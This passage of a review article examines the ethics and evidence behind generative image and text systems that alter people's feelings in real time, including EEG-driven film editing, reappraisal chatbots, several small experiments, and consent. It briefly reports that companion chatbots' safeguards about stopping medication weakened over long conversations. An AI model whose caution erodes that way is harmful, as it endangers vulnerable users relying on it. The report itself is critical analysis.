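# Ethical risks of using generative images and text to change how people feel in real time

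## How generated images and text are used to change feelings

A real-time emotional intervention is a system that produces or alters content, such as a picture, film clip or written reply, within seconds to change how a person feels at that moment. People have long used songs, stories and family photographs for this purpose, but generative models make new material for one person in one situation, fast enough to fit each picture or sentence to the person's response to the last. To judge such a system, one needs to know who decides what the person should feel, what the software does to the picture or message, and how anyone would notice harm.

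Psychologists use *emotion regulation* to mean any attempt to change which emotions one has, how strong they are or how long they last. Two strategies come up often in work on generative systems. *Reappraisal* changes an emotion by reinterpreting the situation that causes it, as when a nervous passenger tells herself that turbulence is normal. *Distraction* turns attention away from the cause, as when the same passenger puts on a comedy.

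Researchers usually rate feelings on two scales, *valence*, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal*, which runs from calm to excited. Terror and quiet despair are both low in valence, but terror is high in arousal and quiet despair is low. A system can therefore calm people without cheering them up, so a designer who promises that users will "feel better" should specify which scale the system is meant to change.

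### How a diffusion model makes or edits a picture

Most of the image systems rely on a *diffusion model*, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by text, a reference picture or another signal. Engineers train one by adding varying amounts of noise, up to complete static, to a vast number of pictures and having a neural network learn to estimate the noise in each. To make a new picture, the software repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, while a text prompt steers each estimate towards pictures that match the words. To edit an existing picture, the software adds a limited amount of noise and then removes it in the same way under a new prompt. A setting called strength controls how much noise is added. At low strength the composition survives and mainly colour and texture change, while at high strength little of the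 original remains. *Fidelity*, how closely an edited image keeps to what the original showed, therefore tends to fall as the emotional change grows. This basic form of editing also redraws the whole frame, so a request for softer light can alter a face.

### The loop, and who controls it

The systems share a loop of five steps. A person or program reads the recipient's state, chooses a target feeling, generates content, shows it, and measures the response, which becomes the reading for the next round. The systems differ ethically mostly in who controls each step.

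| Kind of system | Reads the state | Chooses the target feeling | Steers the generation | Decides when to show the result | Judges the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user words the change | The user | The user | The user's own words | The user, by asking | The user |
| A preset goal drives it | Software, or the user through a rating | The developer or researcher | A standing instruction | Software | Software, from ratings or behaviour |
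| Body signals drive it | Sensors | The developer, through the rule that ties signal to prompt | The signal, within limits the developer set | Software, continuously | The same sensors |
| A therapist drives it | The therapist, with the patient | The therapist, with the patient | The therapist | The therapist | The therapist, with the patient |

An experiment in which people's reappraisals guided a diffusion model belongs in the top row, and software that edits social media pictures to make them less emotionally intense belongs in the row below it. In deepfake therapy, a patient talks by video to a generated likeness of a real person, which a therapist controls.

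Real products mix features from different rows of the table. A person who confides in a general chatbot describes the trouble in her own words, which looks like user control, but the company's training and instructions have already determined what counts as a good reply. The choice of target is the column that deserves the most scrutiny. A user who asks for a gentler picture has at least formed a wish about her own feelings, whereas under a preset goal someone else formed that wish, perhaps months earlier and for all users at once.

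### Body signals: ReTiNA-Cinema and MindPilot

Body signals are the least familiar input to the feedback loop and the easiest to misunderstand. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from November 2026 that redraws a film as it plays, according to a viewer's brain activity. Electrodes on the viewer's scalp would record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The demonstration used 64 channels, each sampled 1,024 times a second. The software filters out slow drift and high-frequency noise, then keeps only the latest two seconds of signal.

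From those two seconds it computes a single number, Lempel-Ziv complexity. For each channel the software writes a string of ones and zeros, according to whether each sample lies above or below the average, and counts how many new patterns turn up along the string. A signal that keeps repeating itself yields few new patterns and an irregular one yields many. The software averages the result across the scalp and compares it with the viewer's own record so far:

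z = (current complexity − running mean) ÷ running standard deviation

The sign of z determines which prompt the system uses, and its size sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a viewer's running mean is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A reading of 0.56 gives z = 1.5, so the system applies the first prompt strongly. A reading of 0.48 gives z = −0.5, so it applies the second prompt weakly. When z is zero, the viewer sees the original film. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues give an example in which one prompt describes a pastel abstract painting and the other describes high-contrast "glitch art". In another mode, a model that can interpret images receives a still every 30 seconds and writes two styles, one that adds detail and one that removes it.

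A fast diffusion model then alters the film frame by frame, at about 15 frames a second on a high-end laptop graphics card. A change in the brain signal begins to show on screen after roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds but takes about two seconds to develop fully. This is because the software recomputes complexity 30 times a second from overlapping two-second windows, and consecutive windows share 98.3% of their data, which smooths the estimate.

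Another version is for two viewers. It selects one of four prompts based on whether each person's complexity is above or below their own average, and sets the strength based on how closely their brain rhythms align. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that two people's rhythms may align simply because they are watching the same film.

The system turns brain signals into pictures, but the team ran no user study and did not test whether the pictures changed anyone's emotions. Their demonstrations played back prerecorded EEG, so nobody's brain was responding to the altered film and the feedback loop was never closed. They state that complexity serves as a control signal and does not directly measure emotion or engagement. Earlier research links higher complexity to alert wakefulness, cognitive flexibility and the states that psychedelics or breathwork induce. These links don't distinguish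 pleasant states from unpleasant ones, so a frightened viewer might well score about the same as a delighted one.

ReTiNA-Cinema also has no target feeling. Its makers tied high complexity to one visual style and low complexity to another. A company could easily swap in the prompts "soothing" and "cheerful", and the result would look like a machine that detects and relieves distress, though it would still rely on the same unvalidated complexity score. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues themselves call for trials that compare real with sham EEG, and warn that showing people their neural states live could cause unintended psychological reactions.

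*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a related closed loop, was tested on live participants. It treats the brain as a black box. The system shows a picture, scores the response, uses the scores to predict which pictures would do better, generates those, and repeats. In one task, ten people memorised a target picture and then looked at generated ones while their EEG guided the search. They rated the pictures as closer to the target over the rounds, though the team dropped four of the ten from the analysis comparing EEG scores with ratings because their recordings were poor.

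Although MindPilot is described as "EEG-guided", its emotion task used participants' ratings instead of EEG to guide the search for more pleasant pictures. Participants rated each picture from 0 (sad, unpleasant) to 1 (happy, pleasant), and the group's average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. In the terms of the table, the task had a preset goal and used self-report as the sensor. The result shows that software can find pictures a person rates as more pleasant, which is a much smaller achievement than relieving someone who arrived upset. Li and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

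### Text systems that offer a new interpretation

Language models can attempt reappraisal directly, because they can supply a different interpretation in words. In the underlying psychological theory, feelings follow from *appraisals*, a person's judgements about a situation. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people after a breakup. Andy thinks it was his fault and feels guilt, while Betty thinks her partner treated her unfairly and feels anger. The same consolation would not suit both, so a helpful friend would tell Andy that a relationship takes effort from two people, and would invite Betty to consider what she might learn from it.

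Their system, RESORT, gives a language model written principles, drafted by psychologists, for six kinds of appraisal. These include whether the person feels responsible, whether they can control what is happening, and whether they can cope with it emotionally. The model either writes a separate reply for each kind, or drafts one reply for the first and revises it for each of the other five. One of the six is whether the matter deserves the person's attention. If it does not, the reply encourages them to focus elsewhere. This is close to distraction, which shows that the strategies can be hard to tell apart in practice.

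Zhan and colleagues tried this on posts from a pool of 400 in four Reddit forums, on anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19. Clinical psychologists with advanced degrees rated the replies for psychological soundness, empathy, harmfulness and factual errors. Replies written under the principles scored significantly better than human-written ones, even when they came from a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on private hardware instead of a company's servers. The comparison included only 41 human-written replies, 20 by a doctoral student in psychology and 21 highly upvoted Reddit comments. A more basic limit is that the people who had written the posts never reported whether they felt better, so the study measured the quality of the replies but not their effect.

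With an image editor that follows the user's words, the user also supplies the new meaning, whereas with RESORT the model proposes it and the user accepts or rejects it. A person who is exhausted or ashamed may find it hard to reject what the model proposes.

### How many people turn to AI for emotional support

Published estimates of chatbot use for emotional support range from under 3% to about a third, mostly because surveys cover different groups and use different questions. The most useful American figure comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, as did one in five of those under 30. About half of American adults did not use chatbots at all, so the share among users was also around one in five.

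British figures look higher. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly sought personal or emotional support from them at least occasionally. The question also covered help with important decisions, which many people would not call emotional support. The sample leaned towards the technically confident, as 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that Enock and Margetts cite. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that one in three people use AI for such support, with nearly 10% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Despite the headline, that estimate includes companionship and social interaction.

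Users' level of distress is especially relevant to an ethical review. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study in which almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress had turned to it for help. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reported that the study surveyed 584 AI users in Israel. Of these, 29.3% had sought support from AI at least once, compared with 47% of the severely distressed. The severely distressed group in a sample of that size must be fairly small, and we cannot tell from the survey whether the distress came before the AI use. Even so, designers who assume their users are only mildly stressed are probably mistaken.

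By contrast, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for this purpose. Nearly all of those who did were also getting help elsewhere, and around two-thirds still wanted more. All of these figures are for chatbots or AI in general. Neither the Pew nor the Oxford survey asked about using generated pictures to change one's mood, so the number of people who do this is unknown.

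### An invented photo app, and where harm can enter

In an invented example, a phone app lets people open a distressing photo and say aloud another way of seeing it. Ruth opens a picture of her brother in a hospital bed, two days after a car crash. She says that he was past the worst by then and that the nurses were taking good care of him. The app transcribes her words, a language model turns them into an editing instruction, and within seconds a diffusion model returns a gentler version with warmer light, fewer tubes, fainter bruises, and his face at rest. The app then asks her for a *momentary rating*, a report of how she feels during or just after using it.

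Ruth describes the change she wants in her own words, so her app is the kind that gives users the most control. Its developer still decided many things for her, including how strong the edit is by default, whether the original stays on screen, how long the company keeps the recording of her voice, and whether a poor rating leads to an even softer picture.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, count an AI system's effect on someone's feelings, or on how their emotions work, as an affective harm if it leaves the person psychologically worse off, reduces their emotional autonomy, makes them less able to manage what they feel, or interferes with their acting as themselves. The definition applies "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual", so a user's good rating cannot rule out harm. It also sets no threshold of severity or duration, so a reviewer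 has to decide separately when a setback is large enough to matter.

With Ruth's photo, the software may mistake her flat voice for calm, or the company may store what she said at a bad moment. The target feeling may be wrong for her, because she may need to stay angry at the driver for a while, or worried enough to visit her brother. The model may remove a real injury from the picture or give her brother a stranger's face, and he has had no say in any of it. Replacing the original with the gentle version is riskier than showing the two side by side, because over time she may lose track of which one the camera took. The rating at the end measures relief within seconds and doesn't measure how she feels next week, yet it is the number a developer will most likely tune the app to raise.

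The loop also repeats, and Ifländer and colleagues argue that many affective harms build up over weeks or months of use, without any single output a reviewer could flag as wrong. For example, Ruth might open the app every night for a month, and a reviewer checking each edit separately could approve all of them.

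## What the experiments with generated images have shown

A system that changes people's feelings exposes them to some risk, which is justified only if they benefit. A review should therefore begin with the developer's claim that the pictures help. That claim holds only if users feel better than they would have without the pictures, since people often feel better after a few minutes anyway, or after talking about what upset them. Two teams have tested this with proper comparison conditions. One found a clear gain from generated pictures and the other found an inconsistent one, but neither showed what caused it.

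### An experiment that turned spoken reappraisals into pictures

Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2026), in *Visually grounded emotion regulation via diffusion models and user-driven reappraisal*, offer the strongest evidence in favour. They recruited 20 healthy adults (ten women and ten men, aged 25 to 55), screened them for a history of psychiatric or neurological disorder, and excluded anyone taking psychiatric medication. They took photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a standard research collection of pictures with known emotional effects. Some were neutral and others unpleasant, including scenes of injury and destruction.

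In each trial, a participant looked at a photograph for four seconds. A microphone icon then appeared, and the participant had 12 seconds to speak while the photograph stayed on screen. Participants only described the scene in half of the conditions, and in the other half they reappraised it by giving it a more positive story or outcome, such as "This person will recover". A grey screen followed for four seconds. In the AI conditions, participants then spent three seconds looking at a new picture that the software had generated from their words and the original photograph. Finally, participants rated how they felt.

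Every participant completed all four conditions: Describe, Describe AI, Reappraise and Reappraise AI. They could speak English, German, Italian or French, and software transcribed the speech and translated it into English for the image model. Participants gave their ratings on a slider from 1 to 9 below five emoticons, and the team converted these to a scale from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). Because participants gave this rating only at the end of a trial, the experiment compares conditions but does not measure how far anyone's mood moved from its starting point.

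### How the model weighs the words against the photograph

The team generated images with Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used diffusion model, and IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a reference picture guide the result alongside the text. This method starts from noise alone and uses the photograph as a second prompt, unlike basic image editing.

At each step of removing noise, the network performs a calculation called attention. It compares each region of the emerging picture with every word of the prompt, and adds up information from the words in proportion to how well they match that region. IP-Adapter runs a second calculation of the same kind, using a short numerical summary of the photograph in place of the words. The software then combines the two results:

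combined output = text attention + λ × image attention

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the photograph has no influence and the model illustrates only the spoken reinterpretation. A higher weight keeps the picture closer to the original scene, so the reinterpretation changes it less.

The real outputs are long lists of numbers, but a single invented number can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a positive value produces healthy skin in the region around an injured arm, and a negative value produces a wound. The user's statement that the arm has healed contributes +2, and the photograph contributes −3. If the photograph has a weight of 0.3, the sum is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the skin looks healthy. If the weight is 0.8, the sum is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and some of the wound remains.

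Pinzuti and colleagues adjusted the weight for each photograph in the Reappraise AI condition because some scenes are harder to reinterpret than others. In the Describe AI condition, they fixed the weight at 0.8 to keep the new picture close to the original. The two AI conditions therefore differed in how the software made the pictures as well as in what people said, which makes them harder to compare.

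The team also trained the add-on further, because the standard version often produced phantom limbs and distorted bodies. They took 160 photographs from the research collection, had a language model write ten reappraisals of each, generated matching pictures, and expanded these into about 18,000 training pairs. As Pinzuti and colleagues point out, the training included no emotional ratings, so the model could not have learned which pictures make people feel better. But the experiment used the same photographs, so the model had already processed these scenes many times. Someone's own snapshot of a hospital ward would be new to it, and the results could easily be worse. The system also had no explicit filter to catch pictures that made people feel worse.

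### The reported results

For unpleasant photographs, the article gives these differences in average rating:

| Comparison | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| Reappraise above Describe | 0.60 |
| Reappraise AI above Describe AI | 1.15 |
| Describe AI against Describe | 0.05, not significant |
| Reappraise AI above Reappraise | 0.818 |

The main result, in the last row, is that people who reinterpreted an unpleasant photograph aloud felt better if they then saw their reinterpretation as a picture. The effect also appeared with neutral photographs, where the picture added 0.34. Generated pictures made no significant difference when people had only described the photograph, whether it was unpleasant or neutral.

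### The gain is probably about 0.55

The four differences in the table do not fit together. Take the average rating under Describe as the starting point. Plain reappraisal is 0.60 above it. Describe AI is within 0.05 of it, and Reappraise AI is 1.15 above Describe AI. Reappraise AI must therefore be about 1.15 above the starting point, and its lead over plain reappraisal is

1.15 − 0.60 = 0.55

This could be 0.05 higher or lower, depending on which of the two Describe conditions scored better, but it cannot be 0.818.

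Other figures in the article support the lower number. The team also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others and some photographs being more unpleasant than others, and it estimated the gain at 0.53. For neutral photographs, the same model implies a gain of 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31, close to the 0.34 from the direct comparison, where the arithmetic is sound. The article also reports that reappraisal raised ratings of unpleasant photographs by 0.88 overall, which matches the average of 0.60 and 1.15, 0.875. If 0.818 were correct, the overall figure would be about 1.0. One caption calls the model's coefficients standardised, which would put them on a different scale, but the formula in the methods section uses the ratings themselves.

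Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) reported 0.818 in a preprint with the same title, before they added the mixed-effects model. The team offers the raw data on request, which would show which figure is correct. Until someone checks the data, a reviewer should use 0.55.

If the smaller difference has the same margin of error as the published one, it is still about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is more modest, at about a seventh of the scale, or roughly one step on the nine-point slider. The reported averages imply that people felt mildly bad after plain reappraisal (about −0.45) and close to neutral when they also saw a picture (about +0.1). They also imply that about half of the total improvement over describing a scene came from plain reappraisal, which needs no image generator.

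The mixed-effects model's standard error of 0.05 makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The model allows for differences in how high people rate things in general, but treats the pictures as helping everyone by the same amount. If the pictures help some people a great deal and others not at all, a sample of 20 gives a much rougher estimate of the average benefit.

### The comparison that is missing

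Pinzuti and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from combining a person's own reinterpretation with a matching picture, and that generated pictures do nothing by themselves. Their evidence for the second claim is the Describe AI condition, in which the software kept close to the original picture. A participant who looked at a wound and described it then saw another picture of a wound, so it's hardly surprising that this didn't improve people's moods.

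Nobody in the experiment saw a pleasant picture unrelated to their own words, so the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people feel better after looking at something nicer for three seconds. The last picture participants saw before the rating was a gentler scene in the Reappraise AI trials and the unpleasant original in the trials without AI. Some of the difference in ratings may just reflect which picture they had just seen.

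One result gives some reason to take the simpler explanation seriously. In the emotion task of MindPilot, the system that searched for pictures people would rate as more pleasant, ratings rose even though participants supplied no words and reinterpreted nothing. Li and colleagues reported no comparison group for that task, so the rise is also weak evidence, but it does show that a picture can get a better rating without expressing the viewer's own thoughts.

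Two extra conditions would have helped test the paper's explanation. In one, participants would reappraise the photograph and then see an unrelated pleasant picture, such as a meadow. In the other, they would see a picture generated from someone else's reappraisal of the same photograph. If the meadow worked as well as the participant's own picture, the benefit would come from pleasantness. If the other person's picture worked as well but the meadow did not, any hopeful version of the scene would be enough. Only a clear advantage for the participant's own picture would support the paper's explanation.

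The answer matters for ethics as well as psychology. In the hypothetical photo app, Ruth speaks about her injured brother and the software redraws him. If a stock photograph of a meadow would comfort her just as much, the app has no good reason to record her voice or alter his face.

### Does a closer match bring more relief?

The team's other argument for the personal picture is that participants whose pictures matched their words more closely tended to give better ratings. The correlation was 0.56 for unpleasant photographs and 0.63 for neutral ones. To measure the match, the team had an AI model write a caption for each picture, converted the caption and the participant's words into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

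A weakness of this method is that Pinzuti and colleagues told the captioning model that each picture "was generated as a positive reinterpretation of a scene", which may have made the captions more cheerful. If so, a high score would partly reflect how positive the participant's words were. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a method that compares words and pictures without captions. The match also still predicted ratings after they allowed for the positivity of the words.

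Even so, the team never deliberately varied how closely the picture matched the words, so we can't tell whether a close match caused the relief. Some photographs are easier to reinterpret than others. A person in a hospital bed can recover, so the words, the generated picture and the rating will all turn out well. Good results on all three are harder to get with a bombed street. Someone who can produce a vivid, hopeful story in 12 seconds also gives the model a better prompt, and may well feel better with no picture at all. A stronger test would generate several pictures from the same words, some matching them closely and some loosely, and assign the pictures at random.

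Pinzuti and colleagues also found that people who used more positive words felt better when a picture followed (a correlation of 0.63), but not reliably without one (0.21). They take this to mean that the picture makes the words effective. With 20 people, however, the two correlations are not clearly different. A rough test that treats them as coming from separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

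### StoryWriter, an earlier attempt at distraction

*Exploring the use of AI text-to-image generation to downregulate negative emotions* (Azuaje, Liew and colleagues, 2023) used older technology than the Pinzuti system and tested distraction rather than reappraisal. Its web app, StoryWriter, asked people to write the opening of a short story one sentence at a time, and showed a generated picture after each sentence. The team chose fiction because writing about one's own trauma can be therapeutic but can also increase distress when nobody is supervising. They hoped the pictures would distract people from whatever was bothering them.

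The app used a generative adversarial network rather than a diffusion model. This older kind of image generator learns by competing with a second network trained to spot fakes. The app's pictures were often blurry or distorted, so the study is better evidence about the idea than about what current software can do.

The first of their two studies had 388 participants, far more than any other experiment on this subject. Each participant first recalled and wrote about either a time when they felt anxious, sad or stressed (295 people) or an everyday routine (93 people). They then rated a dozen emotions from 1 to 7, wrote their story for at least three minutes, and rated the emotions again. 199 people were randomly assigned to use StoryWriter, and the other 189 used an otherwise identical app without pictures.

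The main analysis looked for an interaction, meaning a sign that the pictures made more difference to people who had started out upset. It found none for any emotion. It also found no overall effect of the pictures on the emotion ratings. Azuaje and colleagues had planned some narrower comparisons as well, and these looked better. Among the people who had recalled something upsetting, ratings changed as follows:

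| Emotion | Change with pictures | Change without pictures | p-value, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.72 | −0.23 | 0.002 |
| Sadness | −1.24 | −0.62 | 0.001 |
| Anxiety | −0.61 | −0.46 | 0.445 |
| Stress | −0.76 | −0.59 | 0.359 |
| General negative feeling | −0.72 | −0.58 | 0.423 |
| General positive feeling | +0.25 | +0.43 | 0.294 |

Sadness fell twice as far with pictures as without. Azuaje and colleagues list 22 comparisons but did not correct the p-values for that number, and the more comparisons a team makes, the more likely it is that some will look significant by luck. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0023. The result for sadness meets that threshold and the result for anger only just does, so the gain is probably not due to chance alone. But it did not extend to anxiety or stress, and general positive feeling rose slightly more in the group without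 pictures. When asked whether the app had helped them into a better mood, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 4.94 and 4.84 out of 7.

Azuaje and colleagues also report that StoryWriter users who began upset improved more than those who began neutral. This is weak evidence about the pictures' effect, because people who start out upset have more room to improve. Upset users wrote more when they had pictures, averaging 324 characters compared with 251 without them, so the pictures may have helped only by keeping people writing.

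The second study supports that interpretation. The team asked 54 people, 31 of them with high scores for depression, anxiety or stress, to use StoryWriter for five minutes and describe the experience in their own words. Of the 27 who said that something in the study had affected their feelings, 14 described a good effect, and 13 of those credited the writing. Nine described a bad effect, and four of those blamed the pictures. When asked to rank what had influenced their current mood, 22 of the 54 put the writing first and four put the pictures first.

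Some people did find the pictures useful, looking at them when they were stuck for an idea or borrowing details of a character's appearance. But of the 12 who said that the pictures helped their writing, four felt better afterwards and five felt worse. Another eight found the pictures so disruptive that they avoided looking at them. Of the 31 people who used adjectives to describe the pictures, 15 chose words like "scary", "unsettling" or "creepy". One woman complained that the software seemed to "stack a lot of body parts".

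Better software has made that kind of accident rarer. A more common complaint, made by 28 people, was that the pictures had nothing to do with the story. On average, participants judged only about a quarter of the pictures suitable. This fits the correlation that Pinzuti and colleagues found later. A picture that misses the writer's meaning seems to do little good and can be a nuisance. StoryWriter's developers had built it to regulate emotions, but none of the 54 participants suggested using it for that purpose.

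### When people say what the researcher hopes to hear

Both teams relied on momentary ratings, which are open to *demand effects*. These occur when participants guess what a study is meant to show and adjust their answers to fit, perhaps without noticing. For example, a person who hesitates between two positions on a slider may pick the one that seems to fit the study's purpose.

The Pinzuti experiment gave participants many cues about how they were expected to respond. The instructions told them to reinterpret a scene positively. A machine then produced a positive picture from their own words, and they rated how they felt using a row of emoticons. Because each person went through all four conditions, they could also see which one involved the most effort on their behalf. Demand effects could also explain why generated pictures made no difference in the Describe conditions, since people are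 unlikely to expect to feel better after describing an injury and seeing it again.

StoryWriter's first study was better protected against participants' guesses, because each person used only one version of the app and could not compare the two. Its effects were weaker and less consistent than those in the Pinzuti study. The cruder pictures or the different strategy might explain the difference, but so might guessing, if it produced part of the Pinzuti result.

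Azuaje and colleagues left rating scales for emotions out of their second study, partly so that participants would not guess its purpose. They asked open questions instead, such as "Why do you feel this way?" This made guessing less likely, but it created another problem because a single researcher then had to classify the emotions from people's written answers.

To limit demand effects, researchers can give each participant only one version of the system, or ask at the end what people thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly show a larger effect. They can also tell half of the participants that the pictures are expected to be unsettling. If ratings follow what people were told more than what they saw, the ratings are a poor measure of relief. Pinzuti and colleagues recommend adding measures such as heart rate and skin conductance, which people can't easily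 adjust to please the researchers. But these signals mostly track arousal, so they could show that a person is calmer but not that the person is happier.

The same problem is worse in a commercial app, which is presented as a way to feel better, shows people a picture made for that purpose, and immediately asks whether it worked. A high average rating collected this way is very weak evidence that the app helps.

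### Newer studies, and the lack of patients

There appears to be no published replication of the Pinzuti experiment. *HealBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap that experiment left, because some of its participants saw comforting pictures they had not chosen. The team recruited 24 college students with some symptoms of depression but not enough for a diagnosis. Half picked one of six types of comforting image, such as natural scenery or animal companions, and the other half saw a random selection. After an hour of viewing, 75% of the first group had improved on a standard depression scale, compared with 45.5% of the second. Average scores fell by 3.42 and 1.27 points respectively.

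This result needs caution, partly because one person seems to be missing from the random group's figures. The reported 45.5% matches five people out of 11 but no whole number out of 12, and the reported average drop of 1.27 points matches a total of 14 points shared among 11 people. Nine out of 12 people improved in one group and five out of 11 in the other, a difference that chance would produce about one time in five. The Hamilton scale is also a strange choice for a one-hour study, because it normally covers the past week and includes questions about sleep and weight, which an hour of pictures cannot change. Both groups looked at comforting images, so the study tests the value of choosing them and cannot show whether seeing them is better than seeing no images. The collection also mixes generated images with stills from online videos.

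Xu and colleagues mainly set out to build a score for how comforting a picture looks. They asked which of two pictures was more comforting and checked whether common automatic measures of image quality would pick the same one. These measures were right only 50% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Showing that a new model makes sharper or more attractive pictures is therefore almost no evidence that they are more comforting. The team's own scoring model was right 85% of the time, and they used it to train an image generator to score higher. A developer would still have to show that pictures that look comforting make people feel better.

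Researchers have studied patients mainly in art therapy, where people make pictures with a therapist or in a group. In *Technology-Integrated Art Therapy*, Goldner, Szyfer Lipinsky and Salomon-Gimmon (2026) reviewed 47 studies that used digital tools, from tablets to virtual reality. Only nine were randomised and most were small. They concluded that the evidence was too limited and too varied to establish that such therapy works. They excluded studies in which people only looked at pictures or used them as a general tool for managing emotions, so their review does not cover the kind of app that Ruth uses.

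One trial in the review comes fairly close. Cao and colleagues (2025) assigned 60 older people with mild cognitive impairment to 16 weeks of art therapy with AI tools, virtual reality or traditional materials. The AI group improved more on some symptoms of depression than the traditional group. However, Goldner and colleagues judged that the groups were not comparable at the start, and could not tell whether the assessors knew which treatment each person had received. *Generative artificial intelligence–assisted visual art therapy improves cognition, anxiety, and depression* (Zhuo, Wang and Zhuo, 2026) tested a 12-week programme on a similar group. The programme combined generated pictures with weekly company and discussion, so its results cannot be credited to the pictures.

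A better comparison for an app that shows someone a picture is the same exercise done in the imagination, which is free and sends no private thoughts to a company. Griessenauer, Pfannerstill and Probst set up a randomised trial to make this comparison in *AI-Generated Personalized Visualization of the Safe Place in Virtual Reality*. "Safe place" exercises traditionally ask people to imagine somewhere they feel secure, and the trial compares this method with an AI-generated version of the person's own safe place in virtual reality.

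Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-empowered imagery writing*, propose pairing therapeutic writing with generated pictures, and argue that seeing a painful memory from outside could help people gain distance from it. They have no data and call for a randomised trial. They also ask whether ready-made pictures might weaken people's own ability to visualise, especially in those who already visualise well, and suggest deliberately blurred or abstract images to leave room for imagination. One StoryWriter participant, a woman of 63, made a similar point when she said that "the real photos were going on inside my head".

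Hu and colleagues also differ from the Pinzuti team about what the picture should look like. They would match its colours to the writer's mood, so a sad passage might get a dark picture. Their theory is that people feel understood when their emotions are reflected back to them. The Pinzuti system instead illustrates the more hopeful version of events. Both ideas are plausible, and nobody has compared them.

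### What a reviewer can infer

It is reasonable to conclude that healthy adults rate their feelings somewhat higher in the seconds after they see a gentler picture based on their own words. The evidence does not support the claim that such pictures relieve distress, let alone treat anxiety or depression.

The experiments differ considerably from an app like Ruth's. The participants looked at photographs of strangers, and nothing in their lives depended on what happened to those people. Ruth is looking at her brother, and she may know that the hopeful version is false or badly want it to be true. Either could change how the picture affects her. Pinzuti and colleagues justify their system partly on the grounds that people with trauma or depression often find reappraisal difficult, but their screening was designed to exclude these people. The Israeli survey of AI users suggests that they are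 also likely users.

A developer who wants to claim more should test the app on people who resemble its real users, with their own photographs. The trial should compare the full system with an unrelated pleasant picture and with speaking alone, where people say aloud how else they might see a situation. Each person should be assigned to only one of these conditions. If the full system does no better than speaking alone, the developer should leave the pictures out. Speaking alone produced about half of the benefit in the Pinzuti experiment and does not require altering a photograph.

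## Consent of the person whose feelings are changed

People may have good reasons to refuse a system even if it makes them feel better. Someone may want to stay angry for a while, or to grieve without software taking part. To give valid consent, a person needs *information* about what the system will do and why, *understanding* of that information, *freedom* to refuse without losing something they depend on, and the *capacity* to weigh the choice when they make it. Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, quotes the American Psychological Association's rule that psychologists must seek consent in "language that is reasonably understandable", a standard few terms of service would meet.

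### How real-time use strains consent

Patients usually agree to an operation some time before it happens, but people tend to open a calming app when they are already upset. Distressed people can still make decisions, but they may choose the quickest relief without reading how the app stores their data. For example, someone who opens a photo of her injured brother two days after a crash would struggle to read a consent form carefully.

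The developer can't show her the result in advance either, because each picture starts from new random noise and the same request can produce different pictures. Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, when they built software to make social media pictures less emotionally intense. For one study, they generated eight versions of each picture and discarded the picture if all eight had visible faults. They also removed pictures that barely changed, which left 268 of the original 812. A live app has no researcher to screen the pictures, and a preview wouldn't solve the problem, because looking at the gentler picture is itself the intervention.

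The system may also change after the user has agreed to it. In tests reported in Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), companion chatbots at first discouraged users from stopping medication abruptly, but their safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, so a user who had agreed to a cautious chatbot ended up with a less cautious one. Ifländer and colleagues argue that a system can also reshape a user's emotional responses so gradually that the new ones feel like her own. If so, her approval after six months is weak evidence that she would have agreed to the changes at the start.

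Some effects may weaken once people notice them. For example, a kind message may comfort someone less if she knows a machine drafted it. Operators therefore have a motive to disclose as little as possible.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its ranked list of friends' posts, for 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe two parallel, week-long experiments in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. One showed people fewer posts containing positive words, and the other showed fewer containing negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. The control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

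People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones, by 0.04 points. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points, and more positive ones, by 0.06 points. The team used software to count words from a list and did not measure feelings. As one critic quoted by Meyer pointed out, such software finds a positive word in "I am not happy".

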